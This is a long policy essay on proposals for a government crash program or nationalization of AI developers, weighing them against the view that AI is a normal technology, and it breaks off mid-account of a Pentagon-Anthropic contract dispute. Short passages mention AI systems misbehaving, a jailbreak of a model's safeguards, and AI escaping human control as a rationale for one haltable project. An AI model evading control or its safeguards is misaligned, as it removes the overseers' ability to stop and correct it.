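# Objections to a Manhattan Project or Nationalization for AGI from the View That AI Is a Normal Technology

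## What a crash program or a takeover of AI would mean

A "Manhattan Project for AI" and the "nationalization" of AI companies are two proposals for giving the US government a much larger part in building advanced AI. Private companies now do most of that work. A few of them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models, raise their own money and largely decide for themselves what to build.

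In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). By 2026 some American writers wanted the state to own the AI companies. The two ideas often appear together in public debate, but they have different aims. Supporters of a Manhattan Project mostly want faster development, which the government could in principle fund while leaving every company in private hands. Supporters of nationalization want state ownership, and some of them care little about speed.

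### The original Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American effort, with British and Canadian help, to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a comparison for the Congressional Research Service, Stine (2009) dates the project from 1942 to 1946 and describes its goal as "clear and singular". President Franklin Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the work, under General Leslie Groves. The project tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the next month. The bomb was a deliverable, meaning a specified result whose completion anyone can recognize, and the test made it clear to those who saw it that the project had succeeded.

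A crash program is a government effort that spends heavily to reach one technical goal fast and accepts waste to save time. The Manhattan Project was one. By Stine's figures, it cost about $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, against an early estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In its peak year it took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product. As Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts, Groves and his staff put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes. To save time, they froze the designs of production plants while research on three separate methods was still unfinished. They also skipped the pilot stage, in which engineers find faults in a small plant before building the large one. Shutdowns and extensive troubleshooting followed.

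Most people who worked on the Manhattan Project were not scientists. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used contractors' employment records to put the peak workforce at 125,310, in mid-1944. Turnover was high, at about 20% a month among construction crews at the plutonium site in Hanford, Washington, so total hires through 1946 passed 600,000. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for a couple of thousand people at most, and nearly everyone else was building or running plants.

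The Army did this largely by hiring companies. It awarded contracts, bought sites and placed orders much as a big construction firm would. Brookings, a Washington research institution, lists the chemical company DuPont among the designers and builders of the plants that made heavy water, a reactor material. DuPont remained a private company throughout. So in the Manhattan Project, the model for many proposals about AI, the government funded and directed work that was done largely by private companies.

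The Manhattan Project was also extremely secret. Many workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting sites, and in February 1944, according to Stine, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check while knowing almost nothing about the project. Secrecy helped Groves move quickly, with little regard for ordinary politics, but it also removed most of the oversight Congress would normally exercise over an expense of that size.

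### Artificial general intelligence

AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across all or most cognitive tasks, but definitions conflict, and a crash program would need to pick one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, discuss several in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. One common definition is a unified system that can perform all economically valuable tasks. They point out that the set of valuable tasks changes, because once a machine does a job cheaply, the job loses much of its value and people shift to work that machines cannot yet do. A government using this definition might never be sure that it had finished. A much weaker definition comes from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions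 in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave that a 95% chance by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard the definition as too watered down to reveal much about AI's effects. A government that adopted it might be able to announce success fairly soon.

### Degrees of state involvement

The government has several options between leaving AI companies alone and owning them, and the mildest is research funding. In July 2026, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up science with AI across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Such funding can support a great deal of work without giving the government any say over what OpenAI or Google builds next.

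The government can also act as a customer with special privileges. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can give government orders priority over others. A supplier must fill an order with the highest priority, a DX rating, before any other. For an AI program, this would probably matter most where supplies are tight, for instance in advanced chips or electrical equipment.

Conditions on release go further, because they affect a company's decision about when to sell its product. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes an executive order of June 2026 that lets developers volunteer to give the government access to a new model before release, through a 30-day process. The order did not require licenses. But around the same time, the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, because officials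 believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify the restriction.

Equity stakes make the state a part-owner. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the US government already held shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies, often in return for federal money that had originally come without that condition. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, counts more than a dozen such positions under the Trump administration, which also opened talks with OpenAI about a stake. By Axios' calculation, a 2% share of a $3 trillion AI company would be worth $60 billion. It is less clear how much control that share would give the government, since a shareholder with 2% normally cannot decide what a company builds.

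The government can compel companies to act without owning them. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct some private production and put government orders ahead of others, although it has been used only lightly on AI developers. In 2023 President Biden used it to require developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and information about their large computing clusters. Ordering a company to build a particular system or hand over computing capacity would be a much stronger use of the law.

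The furthest option is full government ownership. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders propose a version of this in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), published on Schneier's blog. They argue that if investors decide the two companies cannot produce growing returns, the companies will collapse, and the best outcome for society would be public ownership and operation of the parts that make products. They would turn the companies into government agencies. The plan is meant to rescue a useful service, and its logic would hold even if AGI were impossible.

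The ordering from funding to ownership is only rough, since a restriction on release can limit a company's freedom more than a minority stake does, although the stake sounds more like a takeover. The Cairo Review's article similarly argues that the word "nationalization" can obscure the questions of who has custody of a model, who may release it and who has the final say on its use. It calls formal seizure "only the outer edge of a broader continuum." Control that grows through contracts, conditions, orders or stakes but stops short of full ownership is often called soft nationalization.

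"Manhattan Project" usually refers to the lower steps, research money and priority contracts, taken on a huge scale toward one goal and perhaps in secret. Some forecasters who expect very rapid progress use it for something closer to a merger of the leading companies under government command. "Nationalization", strictly, means that the state takes ownership or full operating control, but in practice people use it for much less. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* is about partial stakes, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for 50% public ownership of major AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, also spoke of nationalization when he criticized the Sanders bill. The label is at least arguable for a 50% stake but would be wrong for a 2% stake.

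Nuclear language adds to the confusion between a crash program and a takeover. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a "weapon of mass destruction" that oligarchs should not control, using the comparison to argue for public ownership rather than faster development. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She notes that analysts have also compared AI to electricity, which leads to quite different expectations.

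### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Economists class electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that is used across most of the economy and gets much of its value from later adaptations. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, quote four criteria: wide scope for improvement, applicability across a broad range of uses, potential for use in many products and processes, and strong complementarities with other technologies. Technologies are complementary when each makes the other more valuable; a motor, for example, is worth more in a building that suits it.

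For technologies like this, it helps to separate three processes, each with its own pace. In the terms Narayanan and Kapoor apply to AI, invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Diffusion is the social process by which more people and firms start using them, and it can involve changes in how firms work, in social norms and in law.

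The electrification of factories shows how far apart these paces can be. Until the late nineteenth century, most factories had one central steam engine or water wheel, which turned iron shafts along the ceiling that drove the machines through belts. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. But Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that early users mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Machines still had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, which turned all day even when few machines were in use.

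The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around this change. Without heavy overhead shafts, buildings could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster, and could alter one department without stopping the whole plant. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them did not pay. Power from regional utilities also did not become much cheaper until after 1914.

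Narayanan and Kapoor, drawing on an earlier study by Paul David, say that the productivity benefits of electricity did not show up in the statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central station. The eventual gains were large. David and Wright found that output in American manufacturing, relative to inputs of labor and capital, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

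How far this history applies to AI is uncertain. David and Wright trace the productivity surge of the 1920s partly to the labor market, where the end of mass immigration from Europe had pushed up wages and changed how firms hired and kept workers. They also warn against using the dynamo to predict the future of computers, since diffusion depends on private and public decisions that nobody has yet made. The delay also varied by country. Britain built its national power grid later than the United States but then electrified its factories faster, and had roughly matched the American level by the end of the 1930s. Its productivity rose less, though, and David and Wright suspect that differences in schooling and management were part of the reason. The example makes a long gap between invention and benefit plausible for AI, but it can't be used to predict how long that gap would be.

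On the normal-technology view held by Narayanan and Kapoor, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, a tool that people can and should keep under their control. They argue that its largest effects will take decades to arrive, because building and adopting applications takes time even when AI methods improve quickly.

### Two proposals and three objections

A crash program would use public money, contracts and priority claims on scarce supplies to reach AGI as fast as possible, and in particular before China does. Nationalization would put companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic under public ownership, whether to secure a dangerous technology, to share its profits or to keep a useful service running.

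People who see AI as a normal technology object that AGI, unlike the atomic bomb, is not a specific thing to build and deliver, so a crash program would have no clear point at which to stop. They also argue that such a program would put money and talent into invention when innovation and diffusion are harder and slower, and that state ownership would slow the spread of AI and entrench secrecy. The lack of a deliverable is mostly a problem for a crash program, because a government can own a company without settling what AGI is. The concern about secrecy applies to both, at least if the government ran a new project the way Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project.

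## The 2024 commission recommendation and the case for a crash program

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is an advisory body in the legislative branch, with no power to spend money or make law. Congress created it in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to report every year on what trade with China means for national security. Party leaders in Congress appoint its twelve members. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, chose Michael Kuiken, his former national security adviser, and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, chose Leland Miller, who runs a firm that tracks the Chinese economy. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, a podcast interview with both men, Kuiken said the members look for problems that busy congressional staff have not yet reached. He credited the commission with the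 idea behind the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies.

### What the commission asked for

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), dated November 19, contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners considered most important. The first is that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability."

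The commissioners described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." These are two different standards. An AI that matched a competent accountant, chemist and translator might meet the first, but it would not meet the second until it beat the best person in each field. An official who paid contractors by results would need to know which standard applied.

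Under the plan, Congress would give the executive branch funding and "broad multiyear contracting authority" for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". Congress usually provides money one year at a time. A multiyear contract lets a company borrow and build on the promise of later orders, which is useful for data centers that take a long time to construct and connect to the grid.

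The commissioners also wanted the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority rating for defense orders. The Pentagon normally keeps it for a short list of its most urgent programs. Many of the commercial customers whose orders the project would delay would be the same AI companies, buying the same chips for their own products. A wide DX rating could therefore move capacity from one part of the industry to another without adding much in total, at least until chipmakers had built more factories.

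The recommendation is a plan for contracts, and it would not give the government shares in the companies or the power to run them. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) proposes a government-owned, contractor-operated factory for drones and other unmanned systems, but the commissioners did not propose a similar arrangement for AGI.

They left most other questions to the executive branch. They set no budget or date, named no agency to lead the work, and did not specify who would own the finished system. The last omission may be the most important, because a government that "acquires" a capability would normally expect to control it, while an AI company that develops a model under contract would presumably want to sell it to everyone.

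All 12 members voted to approve the report and submit it to Congress. The vote covered the whole document, so one can't tell from it how strongly each member felt about AGI, although the commissioners agreed on which ten recommendations mattered most. Kuiken later recalled proposing the idea to his colleagues and named Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg as the commissioners who worked on it with him.

### The commissioners' defense

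The commissioners mainly argued that being first matters more for some technologies than for others. In the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same report, they wrote that a country with a lead in key technologies, particularly those with first-mover advantages, would "tip the balance of power in its favor". At a hearing on the report, Kuiken applied this to AGI, saying that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got there first (The Washington Times, 2024). The atomic bomb is a poor precedent for a perpetual disadvantage, since the Soviet Union tested its own four years after the United States did.

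In February 2025 Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, defended the recommendation in an interview with Axios. Kuiken said the project had to use "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project had both worked through contracts with industry.

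Kuiken was right about who did most of the work on the bomb, but the government owned the plants and kept the product for itself. A government that only signed contracts with OpenAI or Google would have much less control than General Groves had. Apollo may be the closer comparison because NASA paid companies to build a spacecraft to its design requirements, although NASA could specify what the spacecraft had to do.

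Axios also asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability." He preferred American democracy to the Chinese government and accepted that there would be risks to confront. This is a reasonable answer about which state should have a powerful tool, but it doesn't address the danger that no state could control AGI. His answer also shows that he expected the government itself to end up with AGI, which the contracts he described would not guarantee.

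Schriver said the Trump administration wanted to "unleash the great minds of the country" but was not completely opposed to regulation as the field developed. He said he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

The interview took place soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at much lower cost. Kuiken said this was the kind of event he had warned his fellow commissioners about when he first proposed the program. In his view, Americans should assume that China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than expected.

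### Whether China was racing

The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes *Obsolete*, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, criticized the recommendation on the day the commission published it. Helberg had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the 793-page report and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States build it. He found no evidence there for Helberg's statement, and Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

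Lovely then examined China's published plans. The best known, the State Council's 2017 AI development plan, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its targets for the size of the industry were, in his reading, close to what market forecasters were already projecting. He took this as a sign of ordinary industrial policy, although he warned that official statements from any government deserve some suspicion.

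Lovely also doubted that the commission knew the subject well. Its report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". He noticed the contradiction in the definition of AGI too. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four, while the United States had dozens.

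The lack of evidence is awkward for the commission because its members take pride in their research. On ChinaTalk, Miller said the staff will tell a commissioner when the evidence does not support a claim. They seem to have applied that standard to much of the report, which draws on six hearings and 59 witnesses, but apparently not to the first recommendation.

One reader of Lovely's article replied that a plan from 2017 is little evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want now, since many people have changed their minds about AI since then. The reader added that the technical slips do not affect whether AGI is possible or important, and that China had probably not been racing so far but might start if American officials announced a race. Lovely answered that if a congressional commission could not find evidence for the claim, that was itself fairly convincing.

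Kuiken's remarks to Axios amount to a different reply, that a lack of evidence should not reassure anyone if China could be ahead without American agencies noticing. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, did come years earlier than American analysts expected. But planning on the worst assumption also produced the mistaken belief in a missile gap. The same reasoning would justify a crash program for any important technology, whether or not a rival was working on it, and it gives Congress no way to find out that the program is unnecessary.

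The commissioners used this argument again in 2025, when the USCC recommended a national "Quantum First" goal of having, by 2030, quantum computers that outperform ordinary ones in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. "For the purposes of this recommendation", the commissioners presumed that China was racing to build quantum computers that could break codes, and thought it was probably hiding its most advanced work. They were at least candid with Congress that the race was an assumption. The quantum goal also has a date and three named fields, which the AGI program lacked.

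Evidence published since 2024 mostly supports Lovely's view of the Chinese government's aims. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a powerful tool (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper by one of the commission's senior policy analysts, takes a similar view. It distinguishes AGI as the 2024 report defined it from what Chinese documents call "general AI", which means broadly capable systems that need not match human intelligence. According to Luong, Chinese policy concentrates on goals such as higher manufacturing productivity and on fitting models to particular industries.

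Luong describes two theories of how a country comes to lead in AI. The leading American companies have bet on very large models and superior hardware. China has bet on open models, low prices and rapid use across the economy, and in August 2025 its State Council made widespread adoption the organizing principle of its AI policy. Luong leaves open whether China chose this course or American limits on chip exports forced it to. This matters for Kuiken's argument because a country that lacks the chips for a race might join one if it got them.

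Chinese companies may also have different goals from Chinese officials. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI. Luong reports that Chinese laboratories now contribute methods that developers everywhere use, and that the performance gap with the best American models narrowed sharply in 2025. So a Chinese company could conceivably reach AGI first without a race between governments. Chan and Luong undercut Helberg's claim more than Kuiken's, which was only that the United States should not count on staying ahead.

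### Aschenbrenner's forecast and Gladstone's warning

The commission gave its case in a few lines. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a much longer one in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He thought that if computing power and the efficiency of training methods kept growing steadily, AI might be able to do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027. Companies could then run huge numbers of these automated researchers at once, which might compress a decade of progress into a year or less. The result would be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

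Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals. He also thought that the AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal their key methods and models. He argued that the United States could not trust a start-up with superintelligence, just as it would not have left the atomic bomb to a company like Uber. He wanted a comfortable lead over China partly for safety, because a country only weeks ahead would risk losing its lead if it slowed down when its systems misbehaved.

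From this he predicted that Washington would start taking AGI seriously around 2026 or 2027, and that there would be some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than formal nationalization, perhaps a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government, with a core team of a few hundred researchers working at a secure site. The companies might remain formally private, but the national security agencies would be in charge. That is much more government control than the commission asked for, and closer to soft nationalization than to a large research contract.

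By December 2026 part of Aschenbrenner's forecast had come true. The restriction on Fable 5, the voluntary access to new models before release and the talks about a stake in OpenAI all fit his prediction that the state would become much more interested in the companies. But the government was not running a project to build AGI, since the Genesis Mission pays for the use of AI in science, and the leading developers remained separate, competing companies. His forecast runs to the end of 2028, so the rest could still come true.

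Gladstone AI, a small company that has advised the State Department on AI risks, examined the security problem in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Drawing on interviews with security specialists, data center builders and people in the AI industry, its founders, the brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris, concluded that data centers, supply chains and AI companies were all vulnerable to Chinese spying or sabotage. By one estimate in the report, an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for at least six months. Many important components come from China, and securing a site after construction is slow and expensive.

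The Harrises accept much of Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes, but their findings suggest that the commission's plan is incomplete. If the United States spent heavily on AGI under current security, China might get the results at little cost, as the Soviet Union did when spies passed it plans from Los Alamos. More money and priority orders would get the data centers built sooner but would not make them more secure. The commissioners did not mention espionage or physical security in their first recommendation, although a contract could require measures to address both. The Harrises also worry about who would control a successful project, and want checks on its leaders from the start.

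### What became of the recommendation

Congress has not established the program. In February 2025, Axios reported that the commissioners were still circulating the report among lawmakers and administration officials while Congress was mostly occupied with its budget bill. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee is supposed to study the subject and propose policy, but it has no mandate to build anything.

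On ChinaTalk, after the 2025 report, Kuiken was still proud of the idea, saying "We were way ahead of the curve on that conversation." The host, Jordan Schneider, agreed that he had predicted it but said that "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism handled it for you." The joke was also a serious objection to a program whose main purpose was speed, and Kuiken did not address it.

None of the 28 recommendations in the 2025 report publicly repeats the call for an AGI program. One is classified, and the only public information about it is that it concerns "U.S.-China advanced technology competition". When Schneider asked Kuiken, half in jest, whether it was another Manhattan Project, Kuiken referred him to the classified annex. The commission may therefore have kept some version of the idea, but there is no public evidence that it did.

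In their public recommendations on AI in 2025, the commissioners turned to other subjects, such as having American companies rent out cloud access to advanced chips instead of selling the chips to China. They also warned that China was using robots and other autonomous systems at scale across its economy and military while the United States was "mired in pilot programs and bureaucratic delays". That complaint is about slow adoption of existing technology, which faster progress toward AGI would not obviously fix.

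The USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on November 18, 2026. Two of its ten chapters cover China's use of data and its attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. According to Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report contains 30 recommendations, ten of them priorities. The commissioners want Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, to be subject to independent security assessments and time-limited permits when Americans use them in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data.

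They also want companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales do not take manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The 2024 DX rating had a similar purpose, but the 2026 proposal places the requirement on exporters and does not depend on a government project.

Radio Free Asia's summary of the 2026 recommendations mentions no AGI program, but it does not cover all 30, so it is weaker evidence than the full 2025 list. But Kuiken's own priorities had shifted by then. 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese news site's article about an August Reuters report, quotes him as calling a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation. The commission had just warned that American companies had largely used up the open internet as training material, while China was systematically collecting data from factories, businesses and the physical world.

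New leadership does not easily explain the change. The USCC's *Commission Members* page lists Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair for the 2026 report. Both men had defended the AGI program to Axios, and they were leading the commission when it shifted its focus to data, chips and Chinese models.

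## The case for nationalization and the steps already taken

The commission wanted the government to pay private companies to build AGI. Few people who want the state to own those companies are thinking mainly about China. Some want to rescue a useful service, and some want to take a dangerous technology from its owners. Others worry about humans losing control of AI and think one public project would be easier to guard and to stop than several private ones.

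The US government had not taken over any AI company by December 2026. But it had threatened to force Anthropic to supply its model on the government's terms, then blacklisted the company, and later persuaded Anthropic and five other companies to sign safety promises.

### A rescue after a crash

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, writing on Schneier on Security, propose a takeover that would happen only if investors first lost faith in OpenAI and Anthropic. They point out that the most advanced models are expensive to train and lose their value within months as newer ones appear, so developers have little time to earn the money back. The best models also perform much alike, which keeps prices low, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models only a few months behind. Schneier and Sanders conclude that the two companies might never make lasting profits, although many people would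 miss their products if the companies failed.

In that case Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. The data centers would run like electric or water utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what they could charge. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs. Schneier and Sanders expect that public agencies would be more open about their models than companies are, train them only on properly licensed data and refuse advertisers' money. The agencies would also stop pursuing AGI, a goal Schneier and Sanders call "fanciful and anti-social", and concentrate on making AI useful. In that respect the plan is consistent with the view that AI is a normal technology.

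Some of Schneier and Sanders's economic argument weakens their proposal. If free models are nearly as good as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic sell, users would have substitutes when the companies failed, and the public would gain less by buying the companies. Schneier and Sanders could reply that somebody has to pay to train the free models, and that Americans may not want to depend on Chinese companies to keep doing it.

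Pay is another difficulty, because the plan would put researchers on civil service salaries and let anyone who objected leave. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026), who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, calls these organizations "fickle and temperamental beasts" and stresses that they are not like steel foundries. A government that takes over a foundry can expect to keep the furnaces, but researchers can resign. They would have fewer places to go after a market crash, so the plan is more plausible as a rescue than as a takeover of thriving companies.

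### Taking AI from private owners

Spencer Ackerman does not want nationalization to wait for a crash. His October 2026 column starts from a draft bill, promoted by Anthropic, that would let regulators block the release of a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He reads those thresholds as permission for any smaller harm. That reading is harsh, since a rule about when regulators can block a release does not by itself make smaller harms legal. But he is right that a company wrote the first draft of the limits on its own product.

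He also quotes people who work on the technology. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ackerman does not claim to know whether such warnings are accurate. Many people suspect the warnings are meant to make AI look powerful before the companies sell shares, and outsiders cannot see enough of what happens inside the companies to judge. In his view, the owners are either building something that could cause extinction or committing fraud, and both are reasons to distrust them.

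If the danger from AI is real, there is an obvious argument for taking control of it away from a few executives. If the executives have only exaggerated the danger, the usual remedy is to prosecute them for misleading investors, and a government that seized their companies would own something worth much less than it expected.

Many readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout, so he replied in a second article, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), that the owners should get nothing. He calls the matter a "sovereignty question" and names the Defense Production Act as the means of winning it. A reader had told him that France made huge payments to industry when it nationalized companies in the 1980s, and he wanted to rule out anything similar. His larger aim is to make the American left comfortable talking about taking industries from their owners.

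Ackerman objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the national security state. But the president holds the powers of the Defense Production Act and would probably exercise them through the same security officials Ackerman distrusts. Schneier and Sanders avoid some of this difficulty by relying on Congress, though Congress would have to be willing to take on that role.

### One project that could stop

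Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted a government-led project partly so that the United States would be able to slow down if its systems misbehaved. Others who worry about losing control of AI argue more generally for a single project because moving the work to a few heavily guarded sites would leave fewer places to attack. At present several companies hold valuable models and methods, each with its own employees, suppliers and data centers, and a spy needs to get into only one of them.

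A single project would also be easier to halt. When one company discovers dangerous behavior and pauses, its rivals can continue, and some of its customers may leave. Managers then have a reason to keep the pause short or decide that the problem is minor. A project with no domestic competitors would not face that pressure, and one official could stop all the work.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has some sympathy for nationalization. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, a summary of news reports from early 2026, quotes him as having long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". But he did not think nationalization "super likely on the current trajectory", and he favored a close partnership between governments and companies.

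Security can also be a reason not to centralize the work. A project that pooled every company's methods would be a much more valuable target, and one successful theft could expose them all. Strict secrecy did not keep Soviet spies out of Los Alamos. Centralizing the work probably improves security only if the government guards it much better than the companies do now, which is possible but expensive.

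The ability to halt matters only if the people in charge would use it. The commission's program was meant to win a race, and officials who had justified a project as a way to beat China would find it hard to stop while they believed China was continuing. A single project would also remove the independent developers who might notice its mistakes or publish a warning. To keep it the only project, the state would have to ban everyone else from training the most capable models. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) compares such a ban to the prohibition on private nuclear weapons. A ban on AI training would be harder to enforce, because many companies already know how to train large models and foreign developers could continue.

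The safety case for nationalization depends on believing that AI could escape human control fairly soon, and that a government in a race would give up its lead to prevent that. Someone who thinks of AI as a normal technology would reject the first belief, and even someone who accepts it could doubt the second.

### What the law allows

The Defense Production Act is the law people mention most often. Its priority orders work well for products a company already makes, such as chips. It is much less clear that the president could use the act to make a developer retrain a model or remove conditions from its contracts. Commerce Department rules let a supplier refuse a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment, or if the supplier does not provide the item requested. A developer could argue that its limits on use are part of its regular terms, and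 the government could answer that the law exists to override sellers' preferences.

Either way, Ackerman could use the act to force the companies to serve the public before other customers, but not to take ownership of them. The original 1950 version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953.

The Supreme Court has also limited what a president can seize without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. No law authorized the seizure, and five years earlier Congress had considered and rejected giving the president such a power in labor disputes. In a concurring opinion that judges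 still use, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president has the most power when acting with Congress's approval, less when Congress has been silent, and the least when acting against its will.

Congress has never authorized a president to take over AI developers, so an executive order seizing OpenAI would probably fail in court. Congress could still pass a law allowing it. jhallard assumes that a government with enough at stake will rewrite the law or invoke emergency powers, and that the more interesting problems come afterwards. Such a response seems plausible after a major disaster, but otherwise a majority in Congress seems unlikely to vote for a takeover.

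Even with a new law, the government would have to pay. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, which normally means the market price. In 1951, the Supreme Court required compensation even for the temporary seizure of a coal mine during the Second World War. Schneier and Sanders mention talk of trillion-dollar valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic. At $1 trillion each, buying both would cost about $2 trillion, ten times the $200 billion research portfolio they say Congress manages. After a crash, the price might be a small fraction of that. Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would almost certainly fail in court.

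A government can avoid most of these problems by negotiating for part of a company. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted federal grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10%. The stake was valuable but gave the government little control. TBPN Digest notes that the deal came with no reported board seats and calls it closer to a grant from which the government might profit than to a nationalization. A few months earlier, the administration had allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel on condition that the government receive a "golden share", a special share that lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants. This gave the government considerable control but almost no financial stake. A 2% stake in an AI company would probably resemble the Intel stake, unless the government also negotiated vetoes.

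### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best evidence of how the government might treat an AI company is its dispute with Anthropic. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

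In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes about three months of emails and draft contracts between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

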